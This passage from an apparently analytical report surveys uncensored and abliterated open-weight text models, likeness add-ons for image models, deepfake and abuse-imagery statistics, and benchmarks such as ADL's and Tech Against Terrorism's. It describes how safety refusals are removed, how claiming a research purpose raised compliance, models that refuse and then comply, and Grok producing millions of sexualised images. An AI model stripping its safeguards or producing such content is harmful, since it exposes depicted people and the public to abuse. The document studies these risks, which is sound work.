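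Closing all three accounts would leave 3,959 compressed copies and all 3,471 originals. Anyone could compress the originals again with free software, and Hugging Face itself offers a tool for this. The closures would inconvenience people who can't compress a model themselves, probably until another account took over the work. They would also remove many ordinary models, since the third account has converted more than 26,000 models and only a small fraction are uncensored.

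Triangle104's account has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs states that copies of the models still exist elsewhere, but it doesn't report how many of the models it could still find, which would have been the most direct test of its argument.

### Two earlier surveys

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Bahrad Sokhansanj counted 8,608 model repositories from 1,303 accounts, up to 9 September 2025. He searched names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored", "abliterated" and "unfiltered". He also searched for "roleplay", which will have caught some models whose makers wanted better storytelling and left refusals unchanged.

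Sokhansanj also tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 prompts about topics such as fraud, drugs, disinformation and discrimination. The modified models complied with 80.0 per cent of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2 per cent. (10a Labs quotes 74.1 per cent for the modified models, a figure from an earlier draft.) GPT-5 graded the replies and agreed with Sokhansanj on whether a reply complied in 99.7 per cent of a sample of 300. Larger models did not comply more often than smaller ones. Only about 3 per cent of the modified models' replies were errors or nonsense, so the models still worked after modification.

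These results confirm that the label "uncensored" usually reflects a real difference in behaviour, but 80 per cent is not an estimate for all 8,608 repositories, because Sokhansanj picked one model from each family and favoured large and recent ones. He also did not test every modified model against its own original, and one of the five unmodified models already complied with 39 per cent of the prompts. Some prompts tested Chinese rules on speech, including a request for a poem in praise of Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which few people outside China would call unsafe.

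Lin and colleagues reported the highest count, 11,598 by July 2025. Like Sokhansanj, they used uploaders' descriptions, but they also mapped which models and training datasets came from which others, starting with 17,104 models from keyword searches and other lists. They labelled 2,436 models by hand as censored or uncensored and trained a program to classify the rest from their descriptions and these relationships. For example, the program can classify a model as uncensored if its page lists an uncensored parent and a toxic dataset, even if the page doesn't mention refusals.

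This method correctly classified 98.9 per cent of the models with known labels, compared with 74.2 per cent for keywords alone. The researchers then tested 84 of the models the method had identified on 55 harmful prompts. These models answered 69 per cent of the prompts, compared with 23 per cent for a group of 22 censored models.

### Why the counts differ

| Survey | Uploads up to | Main count | Compressed copies |
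|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | 8,647, included |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | At least 4,609, included |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471 | 8,164, counted separately |

Compressed copies explain most of the difference. Without them, the count by Lin and colleagues falls from 11,598 to 2,951, close to 10a Labs' 3,471. The two totals still aren't equivalent, because Lin and colleagues included merges and models uploaded before 2024, while 10a Labs covered eight more months of uploads, during which Heretic appeared. But it seems reasonable to estimate that there were a few thousand distinct uncensored models in early 2026, each with several versions, rather than ten thousand or more.

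The surveys also use different definitions. Lin and colleagues call any model without adequate safeguards "uncensored", even if nobody modified it. Their list includes Mistral's first base model and GPT-J, the base model Kilcher used for GPT-4chan. 10a Labs and Sokhansanj looked for models that someone had modified to weaken refusals.

All three surveys miss some models. About a third of the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues examined had no description page, so a keyword search can find those models only by name or tag. A person who modifies a model to commit a crime also has good reason to keep it private or to avoid calling it "uncensored".

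Hugging Face began recording creation dates on 2 March 2022 and gave that date to every older model, as Laufer and colleagues explain. Lin and colleagues report that the first 36 uncensored models appeared that day, but this apparent burst of activity comes from the site's records.

Counts of abliterated models alone also differ, for less obvious reasons. In May 2026 Michigan Public reported over 6,000 on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. In September NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, reported more than 5,000, up from none in 2023. Neither explains how it counted or whether it included copies. NCITE's figure of zero for 2023 is plausible, since researchers published the technique in 2024. Its claim that abliterated models have no guardrails is less convincing, because the 12 that Lin and colleagues tested answered 68 per cent of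 harmful prompts, compared with 78 per cent for models uncensored by training.

### Downloads and users

The 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's survey had 43.1 million recorded downloads. One ordinary model from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, alone had 38.4 million. The surveyed repositories made up about 0.4 per cent of the roughly two million on the site.

The figure of 43.1 million downloads can overstate or understate the number of people using these models. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user, and someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again for each new session. The count also leaves out downloads from other sites and from 837 repositories for which Sokhansanj had no figures. In addition, a company may download a model once and then offer it to thousands of customers. Lin and colleagues found from users' conversations that the erotic role-play service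 Muah.AI, which has more than 14,000 active users, ran two uncensored models under new names.

The download figures from Lin and colleagues need even more care. The models they surveyed average 15,461 downloads, or about 179 million in total. Seven models released by Mistral and EleutherAI, including GPT-J, account for 73 million of those downloads, or 40 per cent. People downloaded these seven for many reasons, and nobody had modified them to remove refusals.

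It is also unclear how many people use the compressed copies that 10a Labs emphasises. Sokhansanj attributes only 10.1 per cent of downloads to compressed versions, including 2.76 million in the most common format for home computers. But he reports 9.2 million downloads from mradermacher, which specialises in publishing compressed copies. The two figures conflict unless his labels missed many compressed files, which he admits is possible because he based the labels on descriptions and did not inspect the files.

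### Who makes uncensored models, and why

Most producers of modified models are individuals or small teams using pseudonyms, and nobody has surveyed them about their motives. The best evidence comes from a few who have explained their motives publicly and from the purposes that uploaders list for their models.

Eric Hartford published some of the first well-known uncensored models in 2023 and later made the popular Dolphin series. In *Uncensored Models*, he gives four reasons for making them. First, he thinks the usual safety training reflects American popular culture and liberal politics, and that other countries, religions and parties deserve their own models. Second, refusals interfere with legitimate uses, such as writing a novel with murderers in it, erotic role-play between adults, or satisfying curiosity about dangerous subjects. Third, people should control what they own: "It's my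 computer, it should do what I want." Fourth, anyone who wants to add different values to a model needs to start with one that follows instructions but has no built-in values.

Hartford concedes that OpenAI's safety training is "pretty good" for general purposes and that public chatbots should resist dangerous questions. He holds users responsible for what they do with his models, as they would be with a knife or a car.

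Hartford's second reason is the strongest, because it describes people who lose something when a model refuses. The third supports changing a model on your own computer, but doesn't justify giving the result to strangers. The first and fourth hold only if removing refusals leaves a neutral starting point. Hartford tried to delete both refusals and biased answers from his training data, and a reader asked in the comments how he could recognise bias without adding his own. Ko's finding that abliterated models still leaned toward Beijing's view of Taiwan suggests that much of a model's bias remains after its refusals are removed.

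Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, is more concerned with power. He told NPR, in the report that Michigan Public carried, that a "very small set of entities" decides what AI may say, and that this creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this will "lock in power structure forever". He compares AI to a search engine, which criminals will use along with everyone else. He is working to keep Heretic available even if hosts take down abliterated models.

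Weidmann is right that a developer can use its own models without the restrictions it imposes on the public. Heretic doesn't remove that advantage, because it works only on open-weight models and the most capable models are closed. It does let people use a fairly capable model without a company deciding which questions are acceptable, which matters most to people whose government or employer would like to control the answers. The same argument applies to someone who wants help with a bomb, and comparing AI to a search engine doesn't settle how much help AI should give.

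Sex and fiction make up much of the demand. Of the models that Lin and colleagues found, 3,446 were labeled for sexual role-play and 2,369 for sexual storytelling, though one model could have several labels. Of 52 websites running on uncensored models, 37 offered sexual role-play. Much of this is legal entertainment for adults, but Muah.AI hosted prompts that described child sexual abuse, and when it began removing those prompts, some users looked for ways around its rules.

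Security workers may want these models to write convincing phishing emails for staff training or attack code for testing a company's defences, which ordinary models often refuse to do. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that sells access for this purpose. Its co-founder says it helps defenders "move as fast as possible", while the AI safety expert Andrew Yoon likens abliterated models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. The company had no robust identity checks, so it could not reliably tell defenders from people who intended harm.

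Researchers use uncensored models too. On 1 September 2026, NCITE let members of Congress and their staff question abliterated models about terrorist attacks, to show what the models would do. One of its scientists told NPR that police could use such models to simulate attacks.

Some people also make money from uncensored models. The AI service Venice.ai commissioned the creator of Dolphin to make an uncensored version of a Mistral model, and it charges for use of its own uncensored models by the amount of text processed. Other accounts then published 73 compressed copies of the commissioned model. Commercial models can therefore reach the public through the same redistributors as hobbyists' experiments.

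### Applications built on uncensored models

10a Labs searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to learn what people do with the models. It found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots are the largest group, at 37 per cent, followed by security tools and document-processing programs at 16 per cent each. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Most of that growth came before Heretic and coincided with improvements to Ollama, which suggests that ease of use mattered more than the number of models.

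10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious and the other 75 per cent as ambiguous. Its malicious category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also any content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". That last criterion is broad enough to include a lot of adult fiction. None counted as benign, although a program that summarises documents and happens to recommend Dolphin is probably benign.

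Lin and colleagues reached a much lower figure. Two reviewers read through 229 GitHub applications that used uncensored models and judged 14 of them, or 6 per cent, to be malicious, all for sexual role-play or storytelling. They thought most of the others had benign purposes. The samples are from different periods, so the gap between 6 and 25 per cent does not show that either team was wrong, but the figure depends heavily on who is classifying. Few of these applications seem to be popular. The 1,643 in 10a Labs' sample had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) in total, an average of about seven each.

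### How much of this is hateful

10a Labs has no separate category for hateful content, and NCITE focuses on terrorism. Lin and colleagues do have such a category, and found labels for hateful or insulting speech on 238 of their 11,598 models, or 2 per cent. This figure covers only models whose uploaders chose to advertise such speech. Most uncensored models will write something hateful if asked, and a model that does so unprompted may carry no label.

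The tests also suggest that bigotry is not modifiers' main aim. In Sokhansanj's experiment, compliance rose least for prompts about bias and stereotypes. He suspects that people who make training data for uncensored models care more about removing other kinds of refusal. Lin and colleagues found that uncensored models answered 53 per cent of prompts about hate, insults and violence, compared with 19 per cent for censored models. For malware prompts, the figures were 89 and 30 per cent. Both experiments measured compliance with requests, not unprompted abuse.

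A few of the models and datasets are clearly hateful. Lin and colleagues found a public dataset of racist text generated with an uncensored model. They also found HitlerGPT, whose maker used LoRA to fine-tune a small base model on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. It answered nearly all of 192 prompts about Hitler and racial hatred, while two ordinary models refused more than 90 per cent of them. Like Kilcher, its maker started from a model that had not been trained to refuse, so a search for models with their safety training removed could easily have missed it.

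## Studies of modified image models

Studies of image models have found tens of thousands of modifications made to depict real people, most of them women. The modified model's name usually identifies the person. Surveys of text models found a few thousand distinct uncensored models, very few of them advertised as hateful.

### Why image models are easy to modify

A text-to-image model turns a written description into a picture. In the most common design, called diffusion, the training program takes a picture with a caption c and adds random noise ε to it, which gives a spoiled picture x. The model guesses what the noise was, and training adjusts the weights to make this error small on average:

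L = |ε − ε̂(x, c)|²

Here ε̂ is the model's guess. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time, guided by the user's description. Some newer models use a related method called flow matching. The training formula for images, like the one for text, doesn't measure whether the person depicted agreed to be depicted.

Image models have also tended to be small. The first versions of Stability AI's open-weight Stable Diffusion have about a billion weights, roughly a hundredth as many as OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-120b. Flux, released by Black Forest Labs in 2024, has 12 billion, so size explains less than it used to.

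A single face or drawing style is narrow enough for a small LoRA add-on to learn. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that many makers used as few as 20 pictures of a person, and that one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes. Removing a text model's refusals takes about as little effort, but one uncensored text model can serve many users with different requests. A likeness add-on covers only one person, so people make thousands of them.

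Nobody seems to have counted modified image and text models by the same method, so it is unclear whether people modify image models more often than text models. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models and the pictures made with them, modification is the main activity. Wagner and Cetinic (2025) collected data on 231,252 models there for *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, and 221,304 were add-ons that work only with a larger model.

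### Counting models of real people

*Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of Civitai. Two later surveys show how the site grew.

| Survey | Data up to | Models of real people | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | December 2023 | 13,516 | Civitai's own label |
| Hawkins and colleagues | December 2024 | 34,439 | "Celebrity" tag |
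| Wagner and Cetinic | January 2025 | 33,804 | Civitai's own label |

The last two totals probably cover mostly the same models, so they should not be added together. They are reassuringly close, given that the researchers relied on different labels. The share of models depicting real people hardly changed as the site grew, from 15.5 per cent of all models in the first survey to 15.3 per cent of add-ons in the last. Wei and colleagues also give a higher figure of 23.5 per cent, but they based it on a group of tags that included "realism", which can describe a picture that doesn't show a specific person.

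The 34,439 models had 14.9 million downloads, or about 430 each. In the 2023 data, models of real people averaged 582 downloads, compared with 1,539 for other models, and users had posted fewer pictures made with them. One would expect less use of a model that depicts one person. These figures are a weak measure of the harm to that person, since a single user can make any number of pictures.

### Who the models depict

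Hawkins and colleagues labelled 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face by hand, using their names and descriptions and leaving out rarely downloaded ones. About 2,080 were made to depict a real person, and 96 per cent of those depicted women. The researchers did not individually label the full set of 34,439 models, to which the 96 per cent figure is often applied. The share in the full set is probably similar, because 97 of its 100 most downloaded models depicted women and only one depicted a man.

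Flux seems to have made add-ons that copy real people more popular. Of the Flux add-ons examined on Civitai, 35 per cent copied a real person, compared with 11 per cent of those for Stable Diffusion. By December 2024 the share among new Flux add-ons had reached 44 per cent.

Wagner and Cetinic tried to identify the people depicted by having three language models name the subject of each add-on. They kept only the answers on which the models largely agreed, which left 8,243 individuals. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, followed by adult performers among women and public figures among men. This method leaves out private individuals because it finds only people whom a language model recognises. Hawkins and colleagues did find some people who were barely famous. More than 1,100 of the "celebrity" models had tags referring to Instagram, and one person depicted had fewer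 than 10,000 followers there.

It is much harder to say how many of these models people use for sexual images. Of the 34,439 models, 14.5 per cent had the tag "sexy" and only 0.2 per cent the tag "nude". Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people, so makers had reason not to advertise that use. In the smaller sample, about one model in eight had a name suggesting sexual content, usually because the person depicted worked in pornography. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images and inferred intent from names, tags and descriptions. They found no mention of consent in the descriptions they read.

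Wei and colleagues point out that some pictures of real people, such as satirical pictures of politicians, may be harmless, while naked pictures of celebrities are not. Only 841 of the pictures in their data showed politicians, which suggests that satire was not the main use.

The makers include many casual users and a few very active ones. Hawkins and colleagues counted 2,804 accounts. Half had uploaded a single model, and one account had uploaded 975. Tips on the site came to about $1,500 in total, or roughly 50 cents per account. Some makers earn money in other ways. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) traced 668 models to a single campaign that made models to order and had completed 914 commissions. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) studied Civitai's "bounty" system, which let users offer payment for media they wanted.

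### Sexualised pictures of women in general

Wagner and Cetinic also studied the 40.6 million pictures users had posted on Civitai. The share that the site rated "not safe for work" rose from 41 per cent in January 2023 to 80 per cent in December 2024. In a sample of about 40,000 pictures, a classifier found six women for every man. Of the pictures of women, 85 per cent had a rating above the lowest level, compared with 74 per cent of the pictures of men.

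Civitai's lowest rating level resembles a PG film rating, so a picture just above it may be mild, and automatic classifiers wrongly flag pictures of women more often than pictures of men. Even so, no plausible error rate would turn the six-to-one ratio into an even split. The rise from 41 to 80 per cent reflects what people chose to make and post, which may have changed even if the models did not.

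A small experiment tested the models more directly. The researchers asked the ten most downloaded full models on Civitai for a picture of a woman and a picture of a man, using a one-word prompt each time. The women were mostly nude, and the men often wore professional clothes. Two versions of Stable Diffusion, from which most of the ten derive, showed the same bias less strongly. The experiment resembles a toxicity test on innocent prompts, because nobody had asked for nudity. The results suggest that modification made an existing bias worse, but ten models and one word for each sex are too few to estimate by how much.

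Some of this may be accidental. Anyone training an image add-on needs a caption for each picture, and many people use a program to write them. Over 70 per cent of the add-ons that Wagner and Cetinic could analyse had captions in the vocabulary of an anime picture site with many sexually explicit tags. So did 43 per cent of the models of real people. Someone who wants only to copy a face may therefore train on sexual terms unintentionally, much as a company can weaken a text model's refusals by training it on harmless data. The researchers did not compare versions of the same add-on trained with different kinds of captions, so the effect on the pictures is unknown.

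### Hugging Face in 2026

Most models made to depict real people were on Civitai until it banned them in 2025. At the end of 2024, Hawkins and colleagues found only about 200 among the more popular versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Hugging Face. After the ban, people moved roughly 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to reporting cited by Wagner and Cetinic.

Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that in June 2026 one Hugging Face user was hosting more than a dozen LoRA add-ons explicitly intended for making fake nude pictures of people in and around politics. The people targeted included a former member of Donald Trump's cabinet, sitting members of Congress from both parties and one of the country's leading judges. The file names showed that the add-ons were meant for a model used mainly to make pornography.

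The add-ons all broke Hugging Face's rules against sexual content made without consent. The company had removed some similar add-ons after investigations the year before, but most of the accounts behind them still existed. It did not respond to Transformer's request for comment. The investigation covers few models and gives no evidence of how many pictures people made with them. It is useful because the purpose of the add-ons was explicit, whereas the surveys usually relied on inference.

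A month later AI Forensics, a European research group, studied a different part of Hugging Face, the pages where visitors can edit pictures without downloading a model. Its *Unmoderated by Design* reports that 73 per cent of the requests the group monitored were sexual, and that 83 per cent of those, or about 60 per cent of all requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise someone. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) reports that seven of the nine editors AI Forensics tested produced fake nudes without any attempt to get around safeguards. The Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress (2026) then published a letter asking Hugging Face what it would do about sexual deepfakes.

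The published findings do not establish that anyone had modified the models behind these editors. An editor takes the person's likeness from the photograph the user uploads, so it needs no add-on for that person. If such editors become the usual tool, the number of likeness models will be a less reliable measure of the amount of abuse.

### What modification adds

Earlier data had suggested that sexual pictures don't depend on specialised models. Wei and colleagues found that 88 per cent of the "not safe for work" pictures on Civitai came from models without that label. About two-fifths of these pictures had openly sexual prompts. But a model without the label may still be modified, and some makers had probably trained theirs on sexual pictures without saying so. The finding therefore shows that labels are a poor guide to how models are used, but not that unmodified models would have produced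 the same pictures.

Wang and colleagues compared modified models with their base models. They searched eight hosts and found 23,947 image models whose descriptions advertised something that at least one host prohibits or restricts. They tested 170 of these and 18 base models on 34 harmful prompts, and another AI model scored the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The base models averaged 3.07. The modified models averaged 3.12 on all prompts, and 3.42 on prompts that matched their advertised purpose.

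The difference is small and hard to interpret. The base models' score seems to cover all the prompts, so it and the 3.42 score come from different sets of prompts. Many of the "base" models on these sites are also modified versions of an earlier open-weight model, so the true originals might have scored lower.

A harmfulness score also doesn't measure whether a picture looks like a particular person, which is the point of a likeness add-on. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) reports that all the Stable Diffusion models it tested could produce harmful images, but that their pictures of public figures were mostly unrecognisable or too unrealistic to be useful for abuse. One more modified model may add little for someone who wants nudity in general. But a likeness add-on could make it possible to produce a convincing fake of a particular woman when the original model couldn't, at least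 before good image editors became available.

The total of 23,947 overstates the number of distinct harmful models because it counts versions and copies on different hosts separately. The hosts themselves had mirrored 41 per cent of the entries from elsewhere. About three-quarters of the models were for sexual content, much of it legal, and over a third were for copying protected characters or other intellectual property. There were 935 for depicting real people, far fewer than in the Civitai surveys. Civitai's ban probably explains part of this, and a search for terms such as "deepfake" would also miss a model listed under someone's name.

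Deleting models has limits here too, since about 12 per cent of the 23,947 models remained available through an archive after their original host banned them.

### Racist and extremist imagery

There is very little research on image models that people have modified to make racist or extremist pictures. Wang and colleagues found 23,947 models and classed one as being for hate, harassment or extremism. The true number is almost certainly higher, because they looked for models that advertised a prohibited purpose, and someone who makes a racist model is unlikely to describe it using the terms in a hosting platform's rules.

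GNET coded how white supremacists used generative AI and found that propaganda images accounted for 222 cases, half of all tactical uses, with hateful memes the most common type. This count doesn't show whether the images came from modified models. MEMRI, an organisation that monitors extremist media, says that extremists have developed their own image generators or found loopholes in existing ones, but only the first of these involves modification.

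Extremists may not need a modified model to produce hateful images. In *AnimalFarm*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of 35 racist or antisemitic scenes from 4chan's /pol/ board, replaced the people with animals or a toy character, and gave the descriptions to eight general-purpose image models, some open and some closed, at their default settings. The share of requests that produced a hateful picture ranged from 66.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT Image 2 to 99.3 per cent for an open model from the Qwen family.

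Disguising the human subjects as animals makes this an unusually hard test, so the rates don't apply to open requests for racist pictures. The people who judged the pictures had also seen the original scenes with human subjects, which may have helped them recognise a hateful meaning that other viewers would miss. Still, researchers may have found so few image models built for racism because propagandists who can get such pictures from an ordinary service have little reason to train a model.

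### Child sexual abuse material

The official *Second Key Update* by Bengio and colleagues reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, but it gives no percentage.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to have it removed, publishes the main yearly figures on AI-generated material. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14 per cent more than in 2024. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. If the two yearly totals are comparable, all of the growth came from video, and the number of still images fell by about a third.

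Another measure, the number of reports containing such material, rose much faster, reaching 491 in 2025, up from 193, according to IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can contain many images, so the two measures need not move together. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that both also depend on where analysts search and what the public sends them. The figures are therefore a minimum for what exists and an uncertain guide to how fast it is growing. The same page notes that open-source video models became much more widely available during 2025.

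IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) states that offenders can fine-tune models on photographs of real children being abused, which victimises those children again.

### How this compares with the evidence on text

Kilcher could challenge his critics to name someone GPT-4chan had hurt. That defence is much weaker for a model made to generate nude images of a particular woman, because a sexual deepfake wrongs the person it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake.

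The modification is also more directly linked to harm than it is in text models. An uncensored text model has many uses besides abuse, but a likeness add-on is made to depict a particular person, whom its name usually identifies. Such depictions can be innocent, as with fan art or satire, so the strongest cases are those like Transformer's, in which the maker also stated the sexual purpose.

Models of real people on Civitai outnumbered the original uncensored text models in the 10a Labs survey by about ten to one. The difference is less significant than it seems, because each Civitai model of this kind depicts only one person. For the same reason, the number of these models approximates the number of potential victims better than any count of text models does.

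The evidence on text models is better in one respect, because researchers can safely ask a text model for hundreds of hateful replies and measure the results. Most researchers who study image models of real people have refused, for good reasons, to generate the pictures, and rely on names, tags and download figures instead. They can often tell what a model is for, but not how many abusive pictures people made with it. Image researchers also lack, for racist imagery, the large counts and named victims that make the evidence on sexual deepfakes strong.

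## Comparisons with closed and unmodified models

Yannic Kilcher asked his critics to name a harm that GPT-4chan made possible and that an unmodified model or a list of swear words did not. Anyone who wants to restrict modified models has to answer a similar question, and the answer depends on what the model is compared with. A modified model can add a lot to what a person could do alone but very little to what an ordinary chatbot would already write for them.

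### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for making such comparisons. They define marginal risk as the amount by which open-weight models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search:

marginal risk = risk with open-weight models − risk in the baseline

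The method, adapted from computer security, has six steps. First, the analyst identifies the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources. Second, the analyst estimates how much of this harm people already cause without open-weight models, and third, lists existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal laws. Fourth, the analyst looks for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk. Fifth, the analyst considers how easily society could adapt its defences, and sixth, states the assumptions and uncertainties.

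This order keeps an analyst from counting existing harm as new. For example, if a language model gives biological information that is also on Wikipedia, the model's answer alone is not evidence of added risk.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to child sexual abuse material, against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those six studies could not show by themselves that openness adds risk, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong. None of the seven was about hateful text.

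Some of the paper's authors worked for organisations that release or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, and another, Percy Liang, had organised the statement against Kilcher. Their method does not seem to favour openness, since they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws but "considerable" for fake sexual images.

They also state that the framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't assess risks that nobody has thought of. It covers only intentional misuse, so it would miss a company that accidentally weakens a model's refusals.

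### The choice of baseline

Most objections to the framework concern the baseline. Suppose each new model raises the number of abusive incidents by 5 per cent from its level before the release. Comparing each model with the previous one would show only a small increase, but after 20 releases there would be 2.65 times as many incidents as at the start (1.05²⁰). Bengio and colleagues called this the "boiling frog" problem in January 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the warning. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open release against earlier ones a "slippery slope".

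*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes provisions in some policies that let a company reduce its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Almost any developer could use the thousands of uncensored models online as an excuse to do this.

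A baseline without AI can make one more copy of an uncensored model look dangerous even if deleting it would change nothing, because other copies remain. For decisions about a single upload, it is better to compare the model with what is already available. The baseline without AI is better for judging how much harm open weights have added overall, which is closer to what a legislator needs to know.

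*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses marginal risk but recommends stricter thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer can't add controls once the weights are released. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, develops open-weight models.

### ADL's test of unmodified models

In December 2025 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published *The Safety Divide*, a comparison of open and closed models. Researchers ran ten prompts ten times each on each of 17 open-weight models, collecting 1,700 responses, and also tested two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-5. The prompts included requests for Holocaust denial, for instructions on making explosives, and for the addresses of a city's synagogues and the nearest gun shops.

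ADL combined three rates into a "guardrail score":

score = a × refusal rate + b × (1 − evasion rate) + (1 − a − b) × (1 − harmful rate)

Evasion means giving harmful information after a phrase such as "for educational purposes only". The weights a and b varied by prompt, with more weight on refusal for the most dangerous requests. Apart from one outlier, the open models scored between 57 (Google's Gemma-3) and 84 (Microsoft's Phi-4) out of 100. GPT-4o scored 94, but GPT-5 scored 75, less than Phi-4, so openness can't fully explain a model's score.

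The formula scores a refusal higher than a harmless answer. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.2, a model that refuses everything scores 100, while one that answers every question harmlessly, perhaps by correcting a false claim, scores 60. The outlier, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, scored 99 because it refused nearly every prompt, so ADL left it out of most results. GPT-5 was at a disadvantage because OpenAI designed it to give safe partial answers where GPT-4o would have refused. ADL acknowledges that GPT-5's lower score may not mean its answers were worse.

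The harmful rate is also doubtful, because ADL calculated it by searching responses for words such as "kill", "drug" and "racist". This search could count a reply as harmful for explaining why a stereotype is racist. ADL says that people also reviewed responses, but that some errors may remain. By this measure, 26 per cent of GPT-5's responses were harmful, compared with none of GPT-4o's. Some of that difference may come from GPT-5 discussing subjects that GPT-4o declined to.

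Some of the responses that ADL rightly found disturbing added little risk. The models gave harmful answers to the request about synagogues and gun shops 44 per cent of the time, but most of the addresses were wrong, and anyone could have found the right ones on a map website. The results on bigotry are harder to dismiss, because no open model refused a prompt based on an antisemitic conspiracy theory, and 14 per cent of responses to the Holocaust denial prompt were harmful.

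ADL calls its work an exploratory case study. ADL used few prompts and an unrepresentative sample, and did not report settings that affect the results. Some of the open models were also very small. One had 1.5 billion parameters and gave partly nonsensical answers, so the comparison with GPT-4o does not separate the effect of openness from the effect of size.

ADL tested how developers' own versions of the models respond to prompts and did not change any model's weights, so its study is useful mainly as a baseline. If an unmodified model already repeats a conspiracy theory, a modified one adds less. People nevertheless cite the study in debates about both prompting and fine-tuning, and ADL's summary warns of models that users have "downloaded and modified". The prompts did not have to be sophisticated. One was a single short question that repeated a stereotype about Jews and money, although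 according to the Jerusalem Post's headline on Gilson's *ADL says bots can be tricked into antisemitism*, it takes "a really elaborate prompt".

### Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, included modified models in a pilot test it published in July 2026. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) describes the pilot, which used 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and almost 2,500 single questions in English about terrorism. It covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse that the group had identified.

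The benchmark measures a form of marginal risk, namely whether a response goes beyond what a web search would easily find. About a third of responses did so in a way that would help an attacker. Models fully refused 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of responses, they began with a refusal and then supplied the content. A simple search for refusal phrases would have counted these responses as safe.

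Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest in the pilot, and the group said that "open versus closed was not the dividing line". The pilot included only four closed models, so it is a weak test of closed models in general, but it shows that an unmodified open-weight model can rank alongside the safest of them.

The two abliterated models in the pilot complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests, ranking at the bottom with two unmodified Mistral models. Each model answered roughly 90 questions, so the rates are fairly precise for the two abliterated models, but they can't represent the thousands available. The announcement also omits the compliance rates of the original versions, so readers can't calculate how much abliteration increased compliance.

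Compliance across the models also rose, from 17 to 42 per cent, when the researchers replaced a stated intention to cause harm with a claim to be doing research. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports a separate test in which two commercial services, Meta AI and Perplexity, assisted with 97 and 100 per cent of requests. The two tests used different questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but high compliance rates also occur in models whose safeguards no one has removed.

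Both tests were about violence, and their results may not apply to hate speech. Lin and colleagues found that removing refusals increased compliance much more for malware requests than for requests involving hate, insults and violence.

### Grok in 2025 and 2026

Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 came from a closed model. xAI blamed outdated code in an update, which it said had left Grok "susceptible" to extremist posts by X users, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The news agency JNS reports that the fault lasted 16 hours and that xAI then removed the code and suspended Grok's posting. xAI also said the underlying model was not the cause. Outsiders could not check this claim, but they could see that the posts had stopped.

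A much larger incident began in late December 2025, when X users started asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The total works out to about 490,000 images a day, roughly nine times the daily average that users posted on Civitai in 2023 and 2024.

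The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reached a higher figure from a random sample of 20,000 images. It estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. According to the news summary site Particle News, the group did not look at the original photographs or the prompts, so it could not tell how many of the people had consented.

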